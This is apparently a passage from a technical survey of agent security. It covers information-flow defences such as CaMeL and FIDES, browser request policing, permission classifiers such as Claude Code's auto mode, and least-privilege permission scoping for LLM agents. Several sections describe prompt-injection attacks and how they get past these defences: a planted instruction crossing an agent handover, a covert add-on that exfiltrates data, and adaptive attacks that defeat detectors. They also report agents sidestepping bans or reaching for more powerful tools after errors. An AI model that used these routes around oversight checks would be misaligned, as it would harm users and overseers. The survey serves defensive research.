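address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes)
send_email(to=address, body="We meet at 3 pm")
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before any software opens an email. An attacker who has emailed Ruth can't add a fourth line, but can try to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function uses the tags to allow or deny the call. Here the policy could refuse to send to an address that came from an outsider's email.

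This protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. All three used CaMeL, without additional policies on data. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider. The first two agents treated this instruction as data, so it had no effect on them. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the email.

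The repair is to pass instructions and data separately, so that the second agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the repair. Presumably most of the benchmark's attacks didn't target the handover, which would explain why so few succeeded with CaMeL in each agent despite a serious flaw. The repair reduced task completion, though only modestly for the strongest of the five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe the drop in completed tasks with the original CaMeL on AgentDojo as comparatively modest.

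### Why labels spread, and what FIDES does about it

FIDES, from Microsoft, puts two labels on data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Labels combine as in Denning's lattice. If one email went to Ruth, Tom and Ann, and another only to Ruth and Tom, only Ruth and Tom may read a summary of both.

In an ordinary program, an analyst can often work out which inputs affected a result. A language model processes its whole input together, and nobody can reliably say which sentences influenced the answer. So the answer has to take the combined label of everything in the input:

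*L*(answer) = *L*₁ ⊕ *L*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *L*ₙ

The answer then becomes part of the conversation that the model reads on its next turn. After Ruth's agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it produces counts as untrusted, including a request to send Tom an unrelated reminder. A policy that bans sending email based on untrusted output would block the reminder.

FIDES slows this down by storing untrusted data in variables. Instead of the text, the planning model receives a variable name such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to another tool. A quarantined model can summarise the contents into a second variable. The planner then sends the summary to Tom without reading it. The policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

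For some tasks, the planner needs information from an email. Suppose Ruth wants a calendar entry only if somebody has requested a meeting. The quarantined model can return yes or no, and an attacker can falsify that answer but can't fit a new instruction into it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it. FIDES doesn't prevent the kind of leak Denning found in skipped assignments, so someone who can see whether the calendar entry appears may still learn something about the email.

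No attack in the benchmark succeeded when the policies were enforced. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

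The paper's main reported result, that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, compares the last two rows of the table. The simple average of the four columns is about 84 per cent for the unprotected agent and 50 per cent for FIDES. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, handled the variables better and raised the travel figure from 41 to 68 per cent. Many of the other failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is designed to prevent.

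Costa and colleagues achieved the perfect security score with labels that marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a fair way to test whether the enforcement works, but someone labelling a real mailbox wouldn't have a list of the attacks.

### Routes around the gateway

All three designs assume tools with clear meanings, such as `send_email`, but many agents also have a tool that runs any shell command. If the command is `python report.py`, the gateway receives the script's name but no information about what the script will do. *SkillScope* describes an add-on called deep-work that records a user's working hours. When the user asks for last week's graph, the add-on also leads the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the user's command history. The paper's tool confirmed surplus actions in 6,590 of 68,312 add-ons, almost one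 in ten. Once a script is running, only something outside it, such as an operating-system sandbox, can limit which files and connections it uses.

An agent can also bypass the gateway if it can connect to the network and finds an access token that the service accepts directly. The organisation has to keep such tokens out of the agent's reach, or make the service accept requests only from the gateway. The way a company installs the gateway can also leave a gap. Progent can run as a relay between an agent and its external tools, which requires no changes to the agent, but the relay never receives calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those calls by adding Progent to the agent's own code. Tracking where data came from doesn't help with any of these routes because, as *CONTINUITY* (2026) points out, tracking alone doesn't put a check on every way out.

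### Web requests instead of clicks

An agent that uses a browser may have only tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. A click at the same position could open an email or delete it, depending on the page. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried forbidding an agent to navigate directly to a website. The agent reached the site anyway by searching for it and clicking the result.

Their system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. A request to add a login key to a GitLab account has the same form whichever button produced it. The browser also has the request before encrypting it, so this check can distinguish a comment from a deletion where an operating-system sandbox may not. It works in three stages:

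1. The website's developers publish an *agent sitemap*, which matches requests to named actions. On Amazon, one address means "view cart" and another means "place order".
2. The developers, or a third party the user trusts, write policies for these actions, such as allowing an order only up to a given price. A language model selects the policies that fit the user's request, and the user confirms them.
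3. A browser extension checks every request against those policies.

Simple rules can still leave loopholes. An agent limited to orders under $50 could place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one.

Meng and colleagues tested the extension on two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. Attacks from an existing benchmark were too weak to be useful, succeeding less than 17 per cent of the time against any unprotected model. The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that carried out attacks directly, such as deleting a project. The extension blocked all 12 and added 7 to 15 per cent to page-loading time. The test didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could finish. Every attack needed an action that the policy prohibited, so the result shows that the extension enforced the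 policy, but not that the policy was safe.

Somebody has to write and update a sitemap for each website, and the system adds no protection for actions missing from the sitemap. It also doesn't interpret WebSockets, a type of continuous connection that many sites use for live updates.

### Allowed calls with the wrong contents

If every call passes through the gateway and the rules are right, the gateway can guarantee that the agent never emails anyone but Tom, but not that the email is honest. A planted sentence might make the agent leave a missed deadline out of the summary, and the call would still have the right tool, recipient and format. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into choosing their product from several valid options. ceLLMate has the same limit, because a policy that allows comments on GitLab doesn't restrict what the comments contain.

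CaMeL and FIDES can do somewhat more, because their policies can refuse a call whose arguments came from an untrusted source. But *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) argues that such systems check where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If Tom's new address appears only in an email from outside the company, a strict policy rejects it even if it is correct. A trusted colleague's mistake, however, can pass every label check.

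### What a fair test would measure

The published figures for these designs can't be ranked against each other, because the tests used different attacks, policies and baselines. A fair comparison would give every design the same agent and tasks, and have people write the policies before they knew the attacks. It would report at least the following:

- *Attack success*, with attackers who know how the defence works, next to the rate for an unprotected agent.
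- *Task completion* when there is no attack, compared with the same agent without a gateway.
- *False refusals* and *surplus permissions*, as in the two scores that Sharma and colleagues use.
- *Approvals*, including how often people accept a dangerous request.
- *Coverage*, meaning which of the agent's actions never reach the gateway.

False refusals should be reported separately because even a low rate adds up over many calls. If a gateway wrongly blocks 2 per cent of necessary calls, and a task needs ten of them, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent. The task completion score could still be high, because the agent may finish another way. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, many agents that met an error turned to a more powerful tool.

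## Whether a language model can be part of the trusted computing base

A gateway can enforce its rules with ordinary software, but if a language model wrote those rules, the model is also in the trusted computing base (TCB), the set of parts that a system's security depends on. Many agent systems already depend on models in this way, and engineers disagree about whether this is justified.

### Four jobs that make a model trusted

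1. *Writing the policy.* *Sapien* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns the user's request into rules, and ordinary software checks every tool call against them. Nobody has to write or review the rules. If the model leaves out a restriction, the software enforces the weaker policy.

2. *Judging requests.* In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks shell commands and other risky calls. Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It never receives the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the results of tools, which might contain planted instructions.

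3. *Labelling data.* *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents in which a model screens content before the agent reads it. The paper counts this model as part of the TCB, along with another that checks actions, and makes it a priority to rely on them less. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts models outside the TCB but allows the classification of data to depend on them. The rest of that system would enforce a wrong label as strictly as a right one.

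4. *Restraining itself.* Claude Code also has a mode that skips permission prompts, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. Unless the user has added a sandbox, the main limit on the agent is then its own training. Some developers add a list of prohibitions to the model's instructions. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) objects that this makes an untrusted component its own reference monitor.

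### The case against

The argument against trusting a model has three premises: people must be able to verify trusted components, people know a model's behaviour only statistically, and attackers choose some of the model's inputs.

Anderson's panel wanted reference monitors small enough to verify, and the seL4 proof met that kind of standard for one kernel. Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model, or even a precise definition of "dangerous command" to prove it against. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) therefore says that the policy engine, the data labeller and the other trusted parts must contain no language model. Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on a language model to relying on a processor that only sometimes stops data from running as code. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

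Taken strictly, this premise would also rule out most existing systems. Nobody had verified Chromium's browser kernel, for example. But a model's errors are harder to fix than bugs in ordinary code, which a programmer can usually correct without changing much else. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

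The classifier's measured error rate also depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. The table compares its results with Anthropic's figures, which come from several versions of the classifier.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
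| 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far | 17% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting only actions the classifier judged | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous tasks, counting all actions that changed something | 81.0% |

The last figure is higher because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check. Ji and colleagues designed their tasks to be difficult, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's. But someone deploying the classifier has no single error rate to rely on.

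### Why one error in a hundred is the wrong measure

Suppose a judge wrongly allows one dangerous request in 100, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one error in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. Independence would be reasonable if the attacker drew requests at random from the test set, but attackers choose their requests. Repeating one that the judge always blocks achieves nothing. If the attacker finds one that the judge always allows, it will work every time, and against everyone who uses the same judge. The 1 per cent is the share of test requests that the judge got wrong, which is different from an attacker's chance of success.

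Assuming that repeated attacks are independent can overestimate or underestimate their success rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with a hundred. Some cases were presumably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on them added little.

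Attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed far more often than its published error rate suggests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, using programs that propose an attack, score the result and try an improved version. These attacks broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. For one defence, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent with a fixed set of attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones.

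Four of the defences were detectors that flag suspicious text. Three failed against more than 90 per cent of attacks and the fourth against 71 per cent. One successful attack was a note claiming that, under company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to delete a certain tracking file. The wording doesn't look hostile, so a detector that caught it would probably flag many honest notes too. Using several detectors together didn't solve the problem.

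Nasr and colleagues gave their programs a great deal of computing power and, in the detector tests, access to each detector's confidence score. An outsider attacking a commercial service may have neither. But the researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people, some of whom had little information about the target, and the entrants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

Later tests of other designs gave mixed results. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) tested a judge that keeps its own record of what the user wants. Before any special training, the judge stopped every attack in the original test, but only by rejecting nearly everything. Attacks written to target the judge, its record or both succeeded in 12.5 to 37.5 per cent of cases. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that tries to establish what caused each tool call. With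 up to 200 attempts per case, attackers succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases with one model and 9.8 per cent with another. The AttriGuard figures come from the defence's developers and need independent confirmation.

### People make mistakes too

One reply is that the model often replaces a person who does worse. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 143. Only six of the commands that testers refused would have got past the classifier, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone.

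*Agent libOS* (2026) counts the person who accepts an approval request as part of the TCB. Nobody can verify that person or a language model, so replacing a tired reviewer with a better classifier can make a system safer. Anthropic's experiment supports this limited claim.

The testers' commands weren't written to deceive the classifier, so the results don't show how it performs against someone who is trying to. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the evaluators had optimised those attacks against an older model. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later got an attack past auto mode in three of five runs. Everyone who uses the same classifier also shares its weaknesses, whereas different reviewers make different mistakes.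 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Letting a model remove permissions but not add them

A model's mistakes do less harm if the model can only narrow a policy. In Progent, a solver enforces this limit unless somebody approves an addition. Without that approval, a bad proposal can stop useful work, but it can't give an attacker any new permission. The solver therefore replaces the model in the trusted computing base for preventing unauthorised actions.

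This reply seems sound, but it depends on the starting policy being acceptable and on whoever approves additions to it being careful. Most of Anthropic's testers were not careful. Progent requests approval only for additions, which may help people pay attention, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Narisetty and colleagues tested a riskier arrangement, in which Progent's model could also add permissions. They disguised malicious requests as necessary, already authorised steps so that the model would permit them. The table shows averages over three groups of AgentDojo tasks.

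| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, disguised attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The disguise didn't help the attacker. But the test used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handwritten attack, and that attack may also have been less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try the kind of optimised attack that had broken other defences, and they describe the result as preliminary. They work for a company that builds security tools on this approach.

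A solver can also check a policy that a model has written from scratch. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts the rules, and the system adopts them only if a solver finds no way for them to violate certain fixed requirements. For example, a requirement might be that content from an untrusted source never causes data to leave the network. The guarantee covers only those requirements, which somebody has to choose. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because software can consistently apply a wrong rule.

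### Writing the policy before reading anything untrusted

If a model writes the policy from the user's request alone, as in *Sapien*, an attacker's text can't influence the policy. This answers the third premise for the policy writer, but the model can still make ordinary mistakes.

Those mistakes can be frequent. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model translated written policies into code in a single step, 62.5 per cent of the policies meant to deny something came out with the wrong meaning. Often the code denied access by default but had no explicit rule against the forbidden action, so another rule could still permit it. In 60 per cent of policies that depended on who owned a record, the model left out that condition. It also changed "the assigned nurse" to any nurse. All of this code could run normally. Single-step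 translation was the paper's baseline for a more careful method, so these figures probably show the problem at its worst.

An attacker who had no part in writing a policy can still exploit its errors. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls before the agent starts work. In AgentDojo tests with two models, the benchmark counted successful attacks only in the travel tasks, one with one model and two with the other. With both models, a planted instruction led to the creation of a calendar event because the check was weaker than the policy clause it was based on. Attackers also caused harm that the benchmark did not count. They diverted payments to payees already known to the user and, with one of the models, caused deletions in nine cases.

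People can analyse a policy written in advance. *Sapien* tests policies by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent, then checking whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that would complete an attack. With this approach, the agent is outside the TCB, but the model that wrote the policy is still in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that translating ordinary language into a policy also needs a precise test of correctness, which an unchecked request to a model doesn't provide.

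The user's request may not be entirely trustworthy either, since people paste in text from emails and websites. Some tasks also require the agent to act on what a stranger has written. In these cases, existing systems often ask the user to approve the action, which brings back the problem of careless approval.

### Training a model to use less authority

In August 2026, Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, reported an attempt to teach restraint to a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. For each kind, they took the agent's highest score during the task and compared it with the level the task needed:

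*excess* = max(*used* − *needed*, 0)

For example, an agent asked to read a bug report and suggest a repair doesn't need to change any files. Editing one counts as excess even if the repair works.

Tu and Tu trained the model on 1,500 tasks, with eight attempts at each. They rewarded it for completing the task and finding the necessary evidence, and penalised it for excess authority. They then tested it on 500 other tasks, with 2,896 attempts in all. *Safe success* means completing the task with the required evidence and without excess authority or forbidden changes. The last row of the table is the sum of the first two.

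| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 64.36% | 98.48% |
| Completed with excess authority | 4.56% | 0.79% |
| All completed attempts | 68.92% | 99.27% |

About 30 of the 34 percentage points of improvement in safe success came from completing more tasks, and the other four came from reduced excess authority. Still, the share of completed attempts that involved excess authority fell from 6.6 to 0.8 per cent, so the model did become more restrained.

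The result may not be typical. Tu and Tu trained the model three times from different random starting points and ran the full test on the best version. That version had 97.6 per cent safe success on a smaller set of 206 tasks, while the other two had about 86 per cent. The 206 tasks came from the 500 in the full test, so the choice of version probably inflated the final score. The tasks were also largely synthetic.

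On ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents turn to more powerful tools after an error, the training lowered the rate of over-privileged choices only from 45.2 to 45.0 per cent under the default instructions. A further 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered it to 38.1 per cent, and also adding an instruction about privilege lowered it to 26.7 per cent. The training seems to have reduced over-privileged choices mainly in situations similar to the training tasks.

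Tu and Tu conclude that training complements permission gates and sandboxes but can't replace them, because it doesn't guarantee enforcement. At the rates they report, an agent that did 100 similar tasks a day would complete about 4.6 of them with excess authority before training and 0.8 afterwards. If a separate gate stopped nine in ten of those errors, one would get through about every two days without training and every 13 days with it.

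## Whether least privilege is well defined for open-ended tasks

Tu and Tu could measure excess authority because each of their tasks came with a statement of how much authority it needed. Real requests come without one. A sceptic can turn this into an argument against applying the principle to general-purpose agents at all:

1. Least privilege is relative to a job, since a permission can be surplus only if some job doesn't need it.
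2. The principle gives a definite answer only if the job determines one smallest set of permissions that is enough to do it.
3. An open-ended request, such as "sort out my finances", determines no such set.

If this is right, *N* is undefined for much of what people ask agents to do, and so is the condition *H* = *N*. This problem differs from the one Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found. Whether a right can leak in an access matrix is a precise question, though no algorithm can answer it in every case, whereas the sceptic denies that what an open-ended task needs is a precise question at all.

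### Minimal sets and least sets

Suppose Ruth asks an agent when the Harbour meeting is. The date is in her calendar and also in an email from Tom. Permission to read the calendar is enough, and so is permission to read the email. Each is a *minimal* set of permissions, because removing anything from it would leave the agent unable to answer. A *least* set would have to be sufficient and also be part of every other sufficient set. Only the empty set is part of both, and it isn't sufficient, so this task has no least set.

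If any finite set of permissions is enough for a job, a minimal one exists. An administrator can find it by starting from the sufficient set and deleting permissions until removing any other would stop the work, although a different order of deletions may produce a different minimal set. A least set exists only if the permissions common to all sufficient sets are themselves enough. The invoice printer has a least set because its code opens one specific bucket and offers no alternative. An agent chooses how to do its task, so it will often have alternatives.

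Ruth could settle the matter by choosing the less powerful of the two minimal sets, but nobody has agreed on how to rank permissions. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give tools of low, medium and high risk the weights 0, 1 and 4. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, uses 1, 2 and 3. Compare one high-risk permission with two of medium risk. On the first scale the single permission is worse, by 4 to 2, and on the second it is better, by 3 to 4. (The two papers don't sort operations into classes in quite the same way, so this only illustrates how much depends on the numbers.)

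Some risks cannot be ranked against each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats threats to confidentiality and threats to integrity as incomparable, and gives them equal weight. A hospital or a newspaper might reasonably give one more weight than the other.

### The comment on issue 745

The GitLab request from Christodorescu and colleagues, "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", looks much more definite, but it leaves open whether the agent should also close the issue, as some people who typed it would expect.

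The user then adds a second request, to summarise issue 745. The agent still needs to read the issue but no longer needs to comment on it, so it needs a new policy. Discarding everything the agent has read and starting again is safe but loses useful context. If the conversation is kept, text that strangers wrote on the issue page could influence the new policy.

The new policy may also need to change, because the agent may discover that issue 745 depends on another one. Christodorescu and colleagues consider such discoveries a highly desirable feature of agents, because users don't have to specify everything in their first message. A policy fixed at the start must either leave out the second issue or include every issue just in case.

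These difficulties support the third premise, but they affect only some permissions. The table sorts a few permissions by whether a reasonable reading of each request would include them.

| Permission | "Comment that we're done" | "Summarise issue 745" |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Every reading | Every reading |
| Write a comment | Every reading | No reading |
| Close the issue | Some readings | No reading |
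| Read a linked issue | No reading | Some readings |
| Delete the project | No reading | No reading |

Even when a request is vague, a permission is unnecessary if no reasonable reading of the request requires it. The coding assistant has permission for about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. Someone unsure whether a summary needs two of them or four can still remove nearly all the others. The sceptic has a point about "sort out my finances", where this test doesn't help much. Some reasonable readings of that request include selling shares and closing accounts, so the permissions in dispute are also the dangerous ones.

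### Least risk for a required chance of success

An agent may fail even if it has every tool, so no set of permissions is "enough" in the sense that it was for the invoice printer. One repair is to ask for the least risk that gives an acceptable chance of success. Let *P*(*S*) be the chance that the agent completes the task with the set *S*, *R*(*S*) the risk of letting it hold *S*, and *t* the required chance. The aim is then to

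minimise *R*(*S*) subject to *P*(*S*) ≥ *t*

Suppose Ruth's agent could look for the meeting's date by checking her calendar, searching her email, or messaging her colleagues. The figures below are invented.

| Tools | Chance of success | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 80% | 1 |
| Messages | 70% | 2 |
| Email | 85% | 3 |
| Calendar and messages | 94% | 3 |
| Calendar and email | 97% | 4 |
| Email and messages | 95.5% | 10 |
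| All three | 99.1% | 11 |

The chances for combinations assume that each tool fails independently. A combination's risk is the sum of its tools' risks, plus 5 if it includes both email and messages, because a prompt injection could then leak Ruth's private mail.

If Ruth requires a 75 per cent chance of success, the calendar alone and the email alone are both minimal, and the agent should get the calendar because it has the lower risk. If she requires 90 per cent, it should get the calendar and messages, and if she requires 95 per cent, the calendar and email. At 98 per cent it needs all three tools, and adding the third almost triples the risk to gain the last two percentage points of success.

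Except in ties, this version gives an answer where the original had none, but someone has to supply a test of success, a figure for each risk, and the value of *t*. The answer depends on all three. If Ruth's calendar contained her medical appointments, she might swap the risk figures for the calendar and the email, and the 75 per cent requirement would then select the email. The cost model for granting permissions to employees needed similar estimates, which administrators rarely have.

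### Taking an action or a tool away

*SkillScope* tests success against a fixed task. An action is over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the agent could finish the task without it. To test the second condition, the system runs the task twice, the second time without the action. A language model then checks whether the main steps and side effects survived and whether the result, which need not be identical, still meets the user's goal.

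The system achieved an F1 score of 94.5 per cent on 200 hand-labelled add-ons, half of them over-privileged. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of problems found. Putting conditions on the surplus actions cut the number that ran by 88.6 per cent, and the agent still completed all the legitimate tasks. So people and software can agree on what a task requires, at least for the tasks tested. But a model wrote those tasks from the add-ons' own workflows, which probably made them clearer than many real requests.

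Removing one action at a time can also mislead when one action can replace another. If an add-on looks up a date in the calendar and then again in the email, the task still succeeds if either step alone is removed. Both steps would count as unnecessary by the paper's definition, although the task needs one of them.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also remove things to see what happens, but they measure the effect as a change in probability. For a tool *x* and a set *S* of other tools,

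necessity of *x* = *P*(*S* with *x*) − *P*(*S*)

In one of their cases, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93 to 5 per cent without the cloud file reader, and to 8 per cent without the tool for creating issues. When it had every tool, it searched the logs from a terminal in 31 per cent of runs, so a policy based on past use would have kept the terminal. But removing the terminal made no measurable difference, because the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead.

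Since necessity depends on *S*, Luo and colleagues need success rates for whole sets of tools, and 47 tools form about 140 trillion sets. They ran 512 experiments on each of three public benchmarks and trained a model to predict the remaining success rates. Their system then looks for sets with high enough predicted success and a small *blast radius*. This is the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from one permitted tool by using each tool's output to operate the next. The system therefore applies the least-risk version of the principle, with blast radius as *R*.

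| Result over 325 tasks | All tools | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Blast radius | 100% | 15.9% |

In a separate test with 486 prompt injections, the share that led to at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2 to 6.1 per cent. These are the developers' own results from simulated environments. The system sorts tasks into about seven roles and gives each role one set of tools, so permissions match the kind of task, not the exact request. Luo and colleagues expect success to fall if many new kinds of task appear.

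For the bug report, the system offered an administrator several sets of tools with similar scores. One replaced the tool for creating issues with a tool for commenting on them, and the administrator chose a set according to the team's conventions. The commenting set's good score is odd, given how badly the assistant did when it couldn't create issues. The prediction may have been wrong, or the benchmark's judge may have required a new issue where a team might accept a comment. In either case, the experiments left more than one acceptable answer.

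Iyer and Suresh Babu put their risk weights to work in choosing a route to the goal. Their system compares routes by

number of steps + λ × total risk

where λ sets how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk. A single high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ, and three low-risk steps score 3, so the system prefers the longer route once λ exceeds 0.5. It then shows the agent only the next tool on the route, and keeps a risky tool hidden until a trusted step has established some fact that authorises it, such as a confirmed recipient for an email.

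In tests of the new system with seven models, planted instructions never led to a call to the targeted high-risk tool. An earlier version without risk weights or authorisation failed in 25 per cent of trials with every model. That is the share of tasks in which Iyer and Suresh Babu had placed a dangerous shortcut, so the identical results across models are less surprising. The new system also failed in 25 per cent of trials when an attacker could forge the authorising fact. Each task had an exact goal, such as `email_sent`, so the benchmark assumed the definite job that the sceptic says open-ended tasks lack. Because each tool has its own weight, the method doesn't account for tools that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

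### Permissions computed when the work is assigned

International experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to set priorities for AI safety research regarded least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement about managing agents. They wrote that an agent should have only the minimum capabilities necessary for its current task and context, and that the scope of those capabilities should adjust as the task changes. This version of the principle does not require a fixed job, but it still depends on there being a minimum at each moment of a task.

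In September 2026, Noyan tested whether software could identify the minimum permissions a task needs from the task's text. The data were 600 synthetic requests to six departments of an invented company, each labeled with the permissions it required, out of a possible 15. An agent received a permission only if its department was allowed to have it, a classifier predicted that the task needed it, and no rule banned the combination. The classifier was a small language model trained on 500 of the requests, and the other 100 were the test set.

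| Condition | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |

The percentages in the middle column are reductions relative to giving every task all 15 permissions. They include permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10 per cent of tasks should lack a permission they needed, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, should be at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left 11 per cent of tasks without a permission they needed and gave surplus permissions to 42 per cent. At the same settings, the small model left 21 per cent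 without a needed permission and gave surplus permissions to 23 per cent.

Noyan concludes that least privilege for each task is feasible. The labels are better evidence for this than the classifier. In earlier work, an independent expert relabelled tasks, and the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.967, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This suggests that people can often agree on *N* for routine office requests and a short list of broad permissions. Agreement would be harder to reach with finer permissions, which may be necessary because one broad permission, to read databases, accounted for 34 per cent of the remaining surplus by risk.

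The test included only legitimate requests, but an attacker who could alter the text of a task might obtain extra permissions. The system also decides permissions before work begins, so an agent that finds out halfway through that it needs another one has to ask for it or fail.

### Paying for extra permissions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a way to handle permissions that an agent turns out to need partway through a task. The agent starts with a small *baseline* of permissions and may request others within an *envelope* set by its owner. A *ceiling* rules out certain combinations of permissions. Each extra permission is a *lease* that expires, and holding it uses up a budget that slowly refills. The budget and the amount each permission uses both build on the risk tokens that JASON suggested for secret documents.

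In the paper's example, a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing build. The budget holds 600 units and gains 5 a minute. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and reading and writing it together would cost 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, and then asks for write access, which a surcharge for repeated requests raises to a combined 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it has finished and gives both permissions back. The total is

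6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units

Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have totaled 240 units. The agent is supposed to notice the difference and choose the plan with the lower total.

The budget also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on *N*. Each extra write permission uses at least 3 units a minute. An agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour unless its owner adds more, so it can't hold more than five extra write permissions for the whole hour. This holds however vague the request is and whatever an attacker tells the agent. But the budget only limits how long the agent holds permissions, and an agent can do harm quickly, such as by leaking a file in seconds.

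Nobody has tested the complete scheme. The build repair example comes from a short simulation with illustrative figures, and Parkinson and his co-authors acknowledge that the costs are arbitrary. Their later experiment with privilege labels tested whether agents respond to visible costs, but it didn't include leases or budgets. If the budget is too small, the agent can't do its job, and if it is too large, the costs won't restrain it.

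### Limits on combinations and influence

Parisel proposes *least autonomy* as an addition to least privilege. It concerns the powers that arise when one agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence. An agent that can't read the payroll may still be able to approve another agent's access to it, or leave instructions in a file that agent will read. Someone who reviews each agent's permissions separately could miss both possibilities.

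The method draws a map of influence. Two agents *meet* if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Parisel then scores how far apart in the organisation their actions can reach. For two resources whose nearest common unit is *D* levels below the top of the company, the score is

*F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

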